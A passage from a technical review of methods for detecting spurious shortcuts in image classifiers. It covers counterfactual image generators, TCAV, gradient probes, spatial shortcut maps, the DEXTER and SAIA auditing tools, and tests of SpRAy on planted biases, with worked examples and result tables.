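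Such errors are common enough to matter. When Xing and colleagues changed only the patient's sex, a separate classifier's prediction for effusion matched the original in 80.7% of cases, though some of the mismatches may be the classifier's own mistakes. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* used the same type of generator as in counterfactual marginalisation and changed only lung size. According to the paper's causal graph, effusion should have stayed the same, but it changed in about 30% of cases. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that, with another generator, changing the disease also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex.

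The average losses on CheXpert are another reason for caution. The classifiers with the two strongest sex biases had an average loss of 0.699 on the generated versions, which is higher than the 0.693 a classifier would get by answering 0.5 for every image. The age-biased classifiers did worse still. These classifiers may have relied heavily on sex or age, but the generator may also have weakened or altered the signs of effusion.

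A generator that changes a factor too little can also make a classifier look less sensitive than it is. Developers check for this by using a separate model to estimate the factor from the generated image, a test that *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) calls effectiveness. Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) changed patients' ages in MIMIC-CXR images, and the apparent age missed the target by 12 to 14 years on average when 10% to 30% of the labels were available. That is more than the ten-year gap between neighbouring versions in counterfactual marginalisation. The average error was about 3 years in the later CheXpert study, so the error depends heavily on the data and training.

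These checks rely on another model. When Xing and colleagues used six public classifiers to check whether their generator had changed effusion in the same images, the success rate ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%, depending on the classifier. Radiologists instead checked the images produced by *RoentMod* (2025), an editor for chest X-rays.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid generators because using one would mean explaining one black box with another. For a healthy image, their method finds a similar image that the classifier labels as diseased and identifies the pixels sufficient for that prediction. It then gradually moves pixels in a small region of the healthy image towards those values until the prediction changes. This shows what would change the classifier's prediction, but it can't show the same patient at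 a different age.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the generator's realism and causal validity, and recommend using them alongside generator checks and conventional testing. The measures are safest for comparing classifiers, since every classifier receives counterfactual images from the same generator. The rise in flip rate from 0.143 to 0.243 with the largest offset is good evidence of added bias. Without a further control, we can't tell how much of the 0.143 comes from bias and how much from generator error.

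### Removing pacemakers by diffusion

Generators can also add or remove objects that are difficult to paste realistically. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) did this with pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays and rulers in skin lesion photographs. They used a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise step by step. Their method adds noise to an X-ray and then removes it, while a pacemaker detector steers each step towards an image with or without a pacemaker. A mask computed during this process limits the changes to a small area.

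The researchers trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased patients had the artifact. At 50%, the artifact gave no information about the disease. They then added the artifact to test images that lacked it, removed it from those that had it, and measured the absolute mean shift:

| Artifact | Diagnosis | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | Enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
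| Chest drain | Collapsed lung | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler | Malignant lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The shifts shrank as the correlation weakened, which supports the test. But pacemakers still moved predictions by 0.12 after balanced training, so this measure needs a reference point as well.

In the most biased classifier, removing pacemakers moved the average score by 0.40 in one direction, and adding them moved it by 0.26 in the other. After balanced training, these signed mean shifts were only 0.01 and 0.02. The remaining shifts in individual predictions were rises and falls that nearly cancelled out, as one would expect if editing disturbed the images without pushing predictions towards either diagnosis.

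Variance and flip rate don't measure the direction of a change, so they can't distinguish a consistent shift in one direction from this kind of disturbance. Ibrahim and colleagues could run a similar check by reporting the average change in score between the male and female versions of each patient.

The generator itself could still cause a consistent shift in predictions. Weng and colleagues warn that it may reproduce correlations from its own training data and remove signs of disease along with the pacemaker. They reduced this risk by training the pacemaker detector only on diseased patients and by keeping the edits small. A mask protects much less when the factor is age or sex, because the generator has to change the whole image.

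## Ranking a model's internal features as suspected biases

With SpRAy and GEBI, a person has to work out what the images in each cluster share. Newer methods try to reduce this work, either by ranking a network's internal features, as Salient ImageNet and neural PCA do, or by describing the suspected bias in words. Several build on the idea that a concept such as "striped" corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity.

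### Concept activation vectors

When a network processes a picture, each layer outputs a list of numbers called activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, showed how to find the direction in which this list changes when a chosen concept is present. For "striped", the user collects pictures of striped things (30 can be enough) and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.

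The next step is to measure how a class score responds to a small move in that direction. If a is the list of activations for picture *x*, h(a) is the raw score for the class, and v is the CAV scaled to length 1, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score changes with each activation. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the gradient is (2, −1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is their dot product, 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small move towards "striped" raises the score by 0.4 per unit.

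Kim and colleagues summarise a whole class with the TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs"), the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a CAV, so they typically train 500 CAVs against different random sets. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

TCAV was tested on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. Four networks were trained on versions in which the captions matched the class to different degrees. Accuracy on pictures without captions gave a rough estimate of how much each network relied on the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched this estimate. Fifty people looked at attribution maps for two of the networks and identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

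### A local slope and a full insertion

Sensitivity is the slope of the score at one point, while counterfactual bias insertion measures the change in score after adding the whole artifact. The two can differ because the later layers of a network are nonlinear. Suppose a black frame moves a photograph's activations 3 units along the "frame" direction. If the score stays flat for the first unit and then rises by 2 per unit, the slope at the start is zero but the insertion raises the score by 4. If the score instead rises by 1 per unit for half a unit and then falls by 2 per unit, the slope at the start is positive but the insertion lowers the score by 4.5.

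A real insertion also changes more than one concept. For example, a frame covers skin, which moves the activations in directions that the CAV doesn't include.

In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) measured how well TCAV slopes match actual changes in a model's predictions. They trained a network on microscope images of lymph nodes after raising the contrast of the cancerous tissue. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3%, which is nearly invisible, and recorded how far the prediction moved. The TCAV slopes ranked the images by this movement no better than chance (a Kendall's τ of −0.09, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Taking a larger step along the same kind of vector and recomputing the prediction gave a τ of 0.85, so the direction was useful even though the slope was a poor guide to the size of each change.

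TCAV is designed for whole classes, so ranking single images is a demanding test, but it also had trouble with classes. Pfau and colleagues tested concepts they expected to be irrelevant, such as texture for great white sharks, and TCAV's significance test accepted them all. Their own test, which compares a concept with vectors trained on shuffled labels, rejected them all after correction for multiple comparisons.

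TCAV also discards the size of the slope, so a class in which every sensitivity is 0.01 gets the same score as one in which every sensitivity is 10. *Best of both worlds* (2021) notes that even a large slope doesn't show how much the concept contributed to a decision. *α-TCAV* (2026) warns that counting each picture only as positive or negative can make the score vary widely. For explanations in words, *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) reports both the slope along a direction derived from the text and the change in score after steps of increasing size.

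### Concepts that the network never learned

A layer's activations can contain information about an artifact that the network doesn't use. Rane and colleagues audited a skin lesion network on images with an added microscope lens, which was absent from its training data. As they raised the correlation between lens and melanoma in the audit images from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe, which measures how well a linear model can read a concept from the activations, assigned the lens a growing share of the total importance, up to 12%. For a timestamp that was also absent from all the training data, the share given by the original type of concept activation vector (CAV) varied between 0.5% and 11% across audit sets.

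Their alternative, ICON, analyzes all the named concepts together. It divides the variation in a layer's activations among the concepts and the diagnosis, and assigns any shared variation to the strongest contributor. In both tests, ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation to the unlearned artifact. It also reports the share of variation that none of the concepts explains. If that share is large, the list may be missing a shortcut, although ICON doesn't identify which one.

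### Gradient probes on unnamed concepts

CAVs and ICON test concepts that someone has already named and illustrated with examples. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* instead extracts concepts from the network's activations and ranks them by how they behave when the network makes mistakes.

A network might recognise waterbirds partly by their shape and partly by the water behind them. If it misses a waterbird (a false negative), the bird still has the right shape, so the missing evidence is probably the water. If it mistakes a landbird for a waterbird (a false positive), the bird lacks that shape, so water probably caused the error. The method looks for concepts that would correct the network's false negatives if added and its false positives if removed.

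For each class, the procedure is:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to the class and cut them into patches.
2. Run the patches through the network and store their activations in a matrix A, one row per patch.
3. Split A into *r* concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which finds matrices U and W with no negative entries such that A ≈ UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept, and U gives the amount of each concept in each patch.
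4. Find the false negatives and false positives in a labelled audit set.
5. For each of these images, compute the gradient of the loss L, which measures how wrong the prediction is, and move the activations one step towards the correct answer: a′ = a − d∇L. Set any negative activations to zero.
6. Record which concepts are active, meaning present in an amount above zero, before and after the step.
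7. Rank the concepts by their bias scores and show the patches that activate each one most.

Let Iₖ(a) be 1 if concept *k* is active and 0 otherwise. The score is

E_FN = average of Iₖ(a′) − Iₖ(a) over the false negatives

E_FP = average of Iₖ(a) − Iₖ(a′) over the false positives

Sₖ = ½ (E_FN + E_FP)

With made-up numbers for the waterbird class, the calculation could look like this:

| Concept | Active in false negatives | Active in false positives | Score |
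|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 20% before, 100% after | 90% before, 30% after | ½ (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.70 |
| Bird shape | 80% before, 90% after | 50% before, 30% after | ½ (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15 |

The researchers treat concepts with a score above 0.55 as biased.

The probe uses the last layer before the class scores. In a standard network, the raw scores are a linear function of that layer, so their slope is the same for small and large changes in its activations. Changing activations is still not the same as adding water to a photograph, though. With two classes, the gradient points in the same direction for every missed waterbird and in the opposite direction for every false alarm, so the score must depend heavily on which concepts the misclassified images already contained.

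The reasoning is weaker when errors have other causes. If reeds hide most of a waterbird, the network may miss it because its shape is obscured, and the gradient step could then add shape as well as water.

### Results on birds, faces and digits

The researchers tested the method on three datasets in which an attribute matched the label in 95% of the training images. The attribute was the background in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA (where the label was blond or not blond), and the colour of the handwritten digit in Colored MNIST.

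The bird results were the clearest. On average, more than 80% of the most activating patches for concepts scoring above 0.55 were background. An automatic labelling program described one landbird concept with words such as "bamboo" and a waterbird concept with words such as "wave" and "sea".

To test whether the flagged concepts affected predictions, the researchers subtracted them from the activations of test images, rescaled the activations to their original overall size, and had the network classify the result without retraining it. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and attribute, such as waterbirds on land.

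| Dataset | Accuracy | Unaltered network | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Overall | 82.1% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | Overall | 95.3% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST | Overall | 76.7% | 76.4% | 72.2% |
| Colored MNIST | Worst group | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

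(The digit results are for an audit set with the same colour bias as the training data.)

Removing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points for birds and 10.4 points for faces. The bird result is convincing because removing random concepts slightly lowered worst-group accuracy. The evidence for faces is weaker because the effect of random removals varied by 17.9 points either way, so some of them probably helped as much as removing the flagged concepts did. If the worst group was blond men, of whom the test set has only 180, the gain is about 19 more faces classified correctly.

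For digits, worst-group accuracy fell with all three audit sets. The researchers suggest that a digit's colour and shape are so entangled that removing one damages the other. A concept above the threshold is only a candidate bias, because the method also flagged one or two concepts on average in networks trained without a colour bias. Removing these lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% with one audit set and to 75.5% with another.

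Retraining with information about the groups works much better. Published methods that do this reach 87% to 93% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 81% to 89% in CelebA, although the Waterbirds figures come from a larger network. Removing concepts is useful mainly when nobody can retrain the network or label the groups.

### Why the face concepts only partly match gender

The flagged bird concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. For faces, the correlation with gender was only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for other concepts, and no concept exceeded 0.4.

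One reason is that the method builds its concepts from patches. A patch of water is enough to identify a water background, but gender affects many parts of a photograph. The flagged concepts included lips, eye make-up, hairlines, long hair and dark backgrounds, each of which gives partial information about gender. The classes were also very uneven, with about 6.5 non-blond faces for each blond one.

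Some of the flagged concepts may not be biases. One concept for "not blond" consisted entirely of dark hair, which a network should use for that label. The researchers think this concept also contains some gender information, but they call the exact aspect ambiguous. Hair colour and hair length occur in the same patches, so NMF can combine them into one concept. Removing that concept would then remove real evidence along with the shortcut.

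### Spatial shortcut groups

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, start with a suspected attribute and look for the parts of an image through which it affects the model. SpRAy clusters the maps of one network, which mix real evidence with shortcuts. Achara and colleagues try to separate the two by comparing three networks:

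- the audited network, which they trained on biased data
- a reference network, which they trained for the same task on roughly balanced data
- an attribute network, which they trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex

For each image, they compute an attribution map from each network, average it within the cells of a grid, and rank the cells. They then measure how closely the audited and attribute networks agree after removing what the reference network explains. If r_AS is the correlation between the audited and attribute rankings, and r_AR and r_SR are their correlations with the reference ranking, this partial correlation is

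ρ = (r_AS − r_AR × r_SR) / √((1 − r_AR²)(1 − r_SR²))

Suppose r_AR is 0.7 and r_SR is 0.6. If r_AS is 0.42, ρ is zero, because the reference network accounts for all the agreement between the other two. If r_AS is 0.7, ρ is about 0.49, which suggests that the audited network uses some of the same regions as the attribute network for reasons unrelated to the task.

Each cell contributes part of this correlation, and the cells with positive contributions form a shortcut map. Swapping the roles of the reference and attribute networks gives a task map. The software joins the two maps for each image and sorts the images into eight groups using NMF or k-means. In chest X-rays, the shortcut maps concentrated around the breast shadow and other areas outside the lungs, while the task maps highlighted the lungs.

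A shortcut map can include regions that neither network relies on much, because a cell's contribution is also positive when both networks rank it lower than expected.

Achara and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with a vision transformer (ViT) and a convolutional network, ResNet-50. They used the groups' error rates in half of the test set to rank the images in the other half by risk. The table gives the share of all errors that fell in the riskiest 20% of images when the method used NMF. It also shows how much the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups shrank when the researchers weakened the shortcut regions inside the network and strengthened the task regions.

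| Dataset and task | Suspected attribute | Errors found, ViT | Errors found, ResNet | Gap reduction, ViT | Gap reduction, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 63.5% | 59.3% | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | Sex | 57.1% | 40.2% | 12.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Waterbirds, type of bird | Background | 48.1% | 73.8% | 9.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Camelyon17, tumour tissue | Medical centre | 43.4% | 46.2% | 3.1 points | 3.5 points |
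| ISIC 2019, melanoma | Source of photograph | 40.2% | 31.5% | 7.4 points | 1.0 point |

Random selection would find 20% of the errors, so the groups can help an auditor decide which images to inspect. But finding errors doesn't establish that the maps locate shortcuts, because groups built from cells with negative contributions, which count against the alignment, contained about as many errors. The high-risk sets from different training runs also overlapped by only 26% to 53%.

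The intervention tests provide more direct evidence, which is stronger for the task maps than for the shortcut maps. Covering the task regions of bird photographs lowered ResNet's accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 points for random regions. Covering the shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points. But in tumour images, covering the shortcut regions widened ResNet's gap between subgroups by 9.7 points. Weakening the shortcut regions inside the network, without strengthening the task regions, didn't reliably narrow the gap for tumours or melanomas. Achara and colleagues think this is because staining, colour and texture, which can reveal where an image came from, are spread across the whole image.

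The method can't discover an attribute that nobody suspects. It also needs a reference network trained on roughly balanced data, and that network is less biased than the audited one. On chest X-rays, the gap was 37 points for the audited ViT and 10 for the reference ViT. A hospital with enough data to train the reference network might prefer to use it instead, and the maps would then mainly help explain what went wrong.

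### Suspected biases in words

DEXTER, by Carnemolla and colleagues, describes in words the pictures that strongly activate a class. The language model BERT fills the blanks in a sentence, and an image generator uses the sentence as a prompt to make a picture. The classifier's response to the picture guides the choice of better words. This takes about ten minutes per class.

In a test on 30 ImageNet classes, the resulting prompts activated the intended class more strongly than the class name alone, averaging 75 out of 100 compared with 65. Nearly all the improvement came from the 15 classes whose main features people had labelled as spurious, where the average rose from 43 to 63. For the other 15 classes, it rose only from 86 to 88.

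To produce a bias report, DEXTER generates 50 pictures of a class. A vision-language model captions each one, and a second copy of the model summarises the captions. Carnemolla and colleagues tried this on classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. Some were trained on balanced data, and others on data in which the younger group was mostly male and the older group mostly female.

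People rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average, but they already knew about the biases, so the ratings don't show whether a reader would have discovered the biases from the reports. The reports also closely resembled ones written from the training images, with an average similarity of 0.90. This is weak evidence that the reports detect bias, because the similarity was about as high for classifiers trained on balanced data.

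A better check was to add the most prominent feature from each report to the image prompt. The classifier's response increased, so the reports contained features it responds to. This is close to an insertion test, except that the image generator may also change other parts of the picture.

DEXTER's words can also help correct a classifier. Carnemolla and colleagues used them to find groups of similar images in CelebA and Waterbirds, then retrained the classifiers to perform well on every group. Accuracy on the worst group reached 91.3% and 90.5%, slightly above the 90.0% and 89.9% from the same kind of training with the true group labels. DEXTER's reports are "data-free", as Carnemolla and colleagues describe the method, but correcting a classifier this way requires a dataset and retraining.

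### An agent that tests its own suspicions

DEXTER does not revise its report based on later tests. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, a language model agent that proposes a feature the audited model may rely on, tests it, and revises the proposal if the test fails. SAIA can generate and edit images, run the audited model on them, and look up the highest-scoring images in a dataset.

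Once the agent reaches a conclusion, such as "the model prefers teddy bears in educational settings", a separate copy of the language model writes two sets of image prompts. Both sets include teddy bears, but only one includes the suspected setting. If the audited model's scores don't differ enough between the two sets of images, the agent starts another round. In the teddy bear example, it found the highest scores came from pictures of children playing with the bear, and revised its explanation. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

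Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with 18 types of built-in reliance. One bird detector, for example, gives lower scores when there is no beach. SAIA's descriptions of what the models relied on predicted their behaviour better than those of agents that didn't check their conclusions. Another language model also compared SAIA's and a competitor's descriptions with the true ones. For strong reliance, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

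SAIA had more trouble with models that relied on combinations of features. It identified both features in four of five models that required two together, but in only one of five that accepted either. Li and colleagues suggest that it stops searching once it has found one explanation that works. This matters for real audits because a classifier can have several independent shortcuts. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than current models, so its success rates are probably out of date.

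The agent also examined two widely used models. It reported that CLIP, which matches images with text, relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These findings depend partly on the image generator, which may draw unusual scenes badly. The language model's assumptions can also limit the agent's hypotheses. The agent did worse on models with unexpected biases, such as an apron detector biased towards men.

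### What people still supply

| Method | Data and labels | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Concept activation vectors | Example pictures of each suspected concept, and pictures from the class | Layer and random comparison sets |
| ICON | Images labelled for every concept and for the outcome | List of concepts |
| Gradient probes | A held-out set with class labels and enough errors | Number of concepts, patch size, step size and threshold |
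| Spatial shortcut groups | Class labels, labels for one suspected attribute, and roughly balanced training data | Number of groups, grid size and map method |
| DEXTER | No images or labels for a report | Sentence template, image generator and language model |
| SAIA | A target object and a set of images to search | Tools, threshold and maximum number of rounds |

The gradient-probe paper describes its method as free of bias labels, but the threshold of 0.55 was chosen before the audit by checking concepts against the known backgrounds in Waterbirds. The same settings were then used for faces without adjustment, which is closer to how an auditor would have to work with an unknown bias.

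None of the methods can determine whether a feature is legitimate. Li and colleagues say their agent is meant to reveal what a model relies on, and they leave users to judge whether that is harmful. For example, a crosswalk is useful evidence that a pedestrian may be nearby, but a car that relies on it too much could miss someone crossing elsewhere.

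## Testing whether screening finds biases that were planted

Researchers can find out which biases a screening method misses by planting a spurious feature in the training data, as Anders and colleagues did with coloured digits, and checking whether the method finds it. Delzer and Bender ran such a test on SpRAy in 2026. Unlike most audits, their test required SpRAy to identify which images contained the feature as well as what the feature was.

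Delzer and Bender needed this information to compare methods for correcting biased networks. Most of these methods require a group label for each image, which combines its class with the state of the spurious feature, such as "smiling, with a bold watermark". Developers rarely have such labels, and Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy for getting them, apart from labelling by hand.

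### Five datasets with a known spurious feature

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain a tumour? | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

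Delzer and Bender chose images from CelebA Blond and Camelyon17 so that an existing feature became strongly linked to the class. They left Follicles unchanged, where growing follicles are usually larger but the correct criterion is the number of cell layers.

Each dataset except Follicles has two versions, each with 500 images per class. In the symmetric version, 490 images of one class lack the feature and 10 have it, while the other class has the opposite split. In the asymmetric version, one class is split 250 to 250 and the other 490 to 10. Eight images from each group of 10 went into the training set and two into the validation set. Earlier tests of correction methods usually had hundreds of training images even in the smallest group.

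The researchers trained a ResNet-18 network on each version. On symmetric Camelyon17, it scored 99% on validation images but only 55.3% on test images with equal group sizes, so it relied heavily on the colour cast. The networks trained on the two versions of CelebA Blond relied less on gender. Their average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies, was 72.7% and 76.2%. This is consistent with networks tending to rely on simple features over complex ones such as gender.

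### From clusters to labels

Delzer and Bender computed the attribution maps with concept relevance propagation (CRP), an extension of LRP that can restrict the relevance to chosen channels. A channel is a part of a layer that often responds to one recognisable concept. They then ran SpRAy's spectral step and tried four algorithms for dividing the images into clusters. The clusters almost never matched the true groups well enough to use.

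They got better results by plotting the images in two dimensions, drawing around the clusters by hand, and giving every image in a cluster the same label. The table shows how well this worked for the smaller groups, with counts of correct images calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Dataset | Smaller group | True size | Size according to SpRAy | Correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square | 10 | 10 | 10 |
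| Squares, symmetric | Bright square | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Healthy | 10 | No usable clusters | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Tumour | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Tumour | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | Early stage, large | 125 | 92 | 70 |
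| Follicles | Growing, small | 114 | 145 | 92 |

(The paper's description of Follicles gives different group sizes, with more early-stage than growing follicles instead of fewer, so those two rows are less certain.)

The researchers got no usable labels for asymmetric CelebA Smiling or for either version of CelebA Blond. They had expected the watermark to be easy to find, since SpRAy had recovered the source tag on horse photographs, but every face photograph had a watermark and only its opacity varied. Among the people who weren't smiling, 24 of the 30 images grouped as having bold watermarks were wrongly included.

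Small groups don't explain every failure. In asymmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy identified nine of the ten unusual tumour images. It did much worse on the healthy images, even though they were split evenly between the two hospitals. About 67% of them got the right label, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Some clusters reflected a feature other than the intended one. In symmetric Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and these formed a more obvious cluster than the colour cast did. The bar appeared only in healthy tissue, which could easily happen by chance because 98% of that hospital's images were of healthy tissue. If ten of them had a bar at random, there would be an 82% chance that all ten were healthy (0.98¹⁰). In CelebA Blond, the images often grouped by background colour instead of gender.

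These clusters did not work as labels for hospital or gender, but they might have revealed real shortcuts. Delzer and Bender had no labels for bars or backgrounds and did not test this.

### Correcting networks with the labels

Delzer and Bender used the SpRAy labels in four correction methods and compared the results with those from the true labels. The table shows the mean rise in average group accuracy on test images across the five dataset versions with a full set of SpRAy labels.

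| Method | What it does | Gain with true labels | Gain with SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 5.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Group DRO | Retrains with more weight on groups that have a high loss | 7.3 points | 6.5 points |
| P-ClArC | Removes the feature's direction from the activations | 13.9 points | 10.7 points |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction | 15.4 points | 12.1 points |

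On average, the SpRAy labels preserved nearly three quarters of the gain, excluding the datasets for which SpRAy failed. One of those was symmetric Camelyon17, where RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 55.3% to 81.3% with true labels, but a user who depended on SpRAy could not have run it.

A fifth method, CFKD, gained 21.3 points on the same five versions without any group labels. It edits each image until the network's prediction changes, and a "teacher" then checks whether the edit changed the real feature or only the spurious one. If only the spurious feature changed, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. The comparison somewhat favors CFKD, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data.

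Wrong labels can't explain all the differences between the two columns. SpRAy mislabelled only three of the 1,000 images in symmetric Squares, yet RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with SpRAy's labels and 79.6% with the true ones. In five of the 20 comparisons, a method did better with the SpRAy labels. Much of this variation probably comes from how the researchers had to choose settings.

### The settings behind a cluster

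SpRAy begins by linking similar maps. The original version gave every link the same weight, but Delzer and Bender describe a version in which the weight depends on the distance between maps *hᵢ* and *hⱼ*:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / (2σ²))

The user sets the neighbourhood width σ. If one pair of maps is 1 unit apart and another is 3 units apart, their similarities are 0.61 and 0.01 with σ = 1. With σ = 3, the similarities are 0.95 and 0.61, which are much closer together. Setting σ too large blurs the clusters together, and setting it too small can break a real cluster into pieces.

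Using only a few eigenvectors may isolate one dominant feature but miss a feature made up of several clues. Of the two plotting methods, UMAP separated groups more sharply than t-SNE but often split the largest group into several pieces, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many groups to expect.

The choice of network layer had the strongest effect on the labels. For Squares, maps from layer 6 clearly separated bright and dark backgrounds, while maps from layer 12 split the larger group into fragments. For the other datasets, one of the last layers before the output usually worked best. The readability of the heat maps did not indicate the quality of the clusters. Some of the faces had easily readable maps but poor clusters, while Squares had good clusters but maps that were hard to read.

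Finding good settings took "considerable trial and error". Delzer and Bender could compare clusters with the true labels and knew which feature they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce their results, so the label table probably overstates how well an auditor would do.

### Why ten images are hard to cluster

If SpRAy links each map to its 10 nearest neighbours, as Anders and colleagues did for ImageNet, a map from a group of 10 must have at least one neighbour from outside the group, because the group contains only nine others. Linking each map to fewer neighbours would avoid this, but only if the 10 maps resemble one another more than they resemble the other 490. Ten faces can differ in pose, lighting and background, so their maps may have little in common.

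Uneven sizes also cause trouble for k-means, which tries to minimise the squared distances between points and the centres of their clusters. Suppose all 500 images in a class vary along some unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 1, and the spurious feature separates two groups by a distance *d* in another direction. Dividing the images by the spurious feature lowers the total squared distance by

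(n₁ × n₂ / 500) × d²

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. For 490 and 10 images, this is 9.8*d*². Cutting the class in half along the unrelated direction lowers the total by about 318 if the variation follows a bell curve. K-means would therefore prefer the unrelated cut unless *d* exceeds about 5.7 standard deviations. With two groups of 250, a distance of 1.6 would be enough.

A person looking at a plot can notice a small, separate group of points even if it contributes little to this total. This may explain why drawing around clusters by hand worked better than the algorithms. DBSCAN, which finds dense regions and doesn't minimise such a total, was the only algorithm that occasionally gave acceptable results.

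### Tuning with two validation images

Developers normally choose settings by comparing scores on validation images. Ordinary accuracy is no use here because models that rely on the shortcut score well on it, so Delzer and Bender used average group accuracy. But with only two validation images in a small group, each image accounts for half of that group's accuracy and 12.5 points of the average across groups.

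A network can easily do well on such a score by luck. If it classifies 30% of images in the two small groups correctly, it has a 0.8% chance of getting all four validation images right (0.3⁴). Someone who tries 200 settings that each produce such a network has about an 80% chance of seeing at least one perfect result, assuming the results are independent. That setting would look like a successful correction, although its network still misclassifies most images in the small groups.

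In the experiments too, the chosen settings were not always the best on test images. P-ClArC removes the spurious feature at a layer the user chooses. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, layer 1 had the best validation score, but layer 6 had the best test score. On Follicles, the chosen setting reached 76.6% on test images, while computing the feature's direction differently, with no other change, would have given 81.1%.

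Wrong labels in the validation set make it even harder to choose a setting. For the smiling faces, the setting chosen for RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels scored only 57.0% on test images. Another setting among the 20 with the best validation scores did about as well as the best network trained with true labels, which scored 68.7%. So the SpRAy labels were good enough to correct the network, but not to identify which setting had corrected it.

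The same difficulty applies to choosing SpRAy's settings. Without true labels, an auditor has no validation score to tell whether layer 6 or layer 12 gave the right clusters. Labelling a sample by hand would help, but if a group makes up 2% of a class, a random sample of 100 images from that class would contain only about two from the group.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, propose a score for CFKD that doesn't need group labels:

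feedback accuracy = edited images that the teacher accepts / all edited images

If 80 of 100 edits that switch the answer to "smiling" change the mouth and 20 change only the watermark, the score is 0.8. A higher score suggests that the network relies more on the real feature, but the score is reliable only if the teacher and the edits are. CFKD brought no improvement on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender lacked the medical expertise to determine what was wrong with the edited tissue images.

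### Explanations with and without a suspicion

Earlier tests mostly examined whether individual explanations, before any clustering, reveal a planted feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) distinguished checking for a feature the user already suspects from noticing one the user doesn't suspect. Earlier work had often mixed these two situations together.

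Researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They then added the feature to images without it and measured how often the network switched to the linked class. This measure is similar to the share of switched predictions in counterfactual bias insertion. A network counted as biased if the rate was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every feature.

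The researchers compared maps using a similarity index on which unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives results for estimating the stage of bone development from hand X-rays. Guided Backpropagation keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network. The other three methods are based on ordinary gradients and gave similar results.

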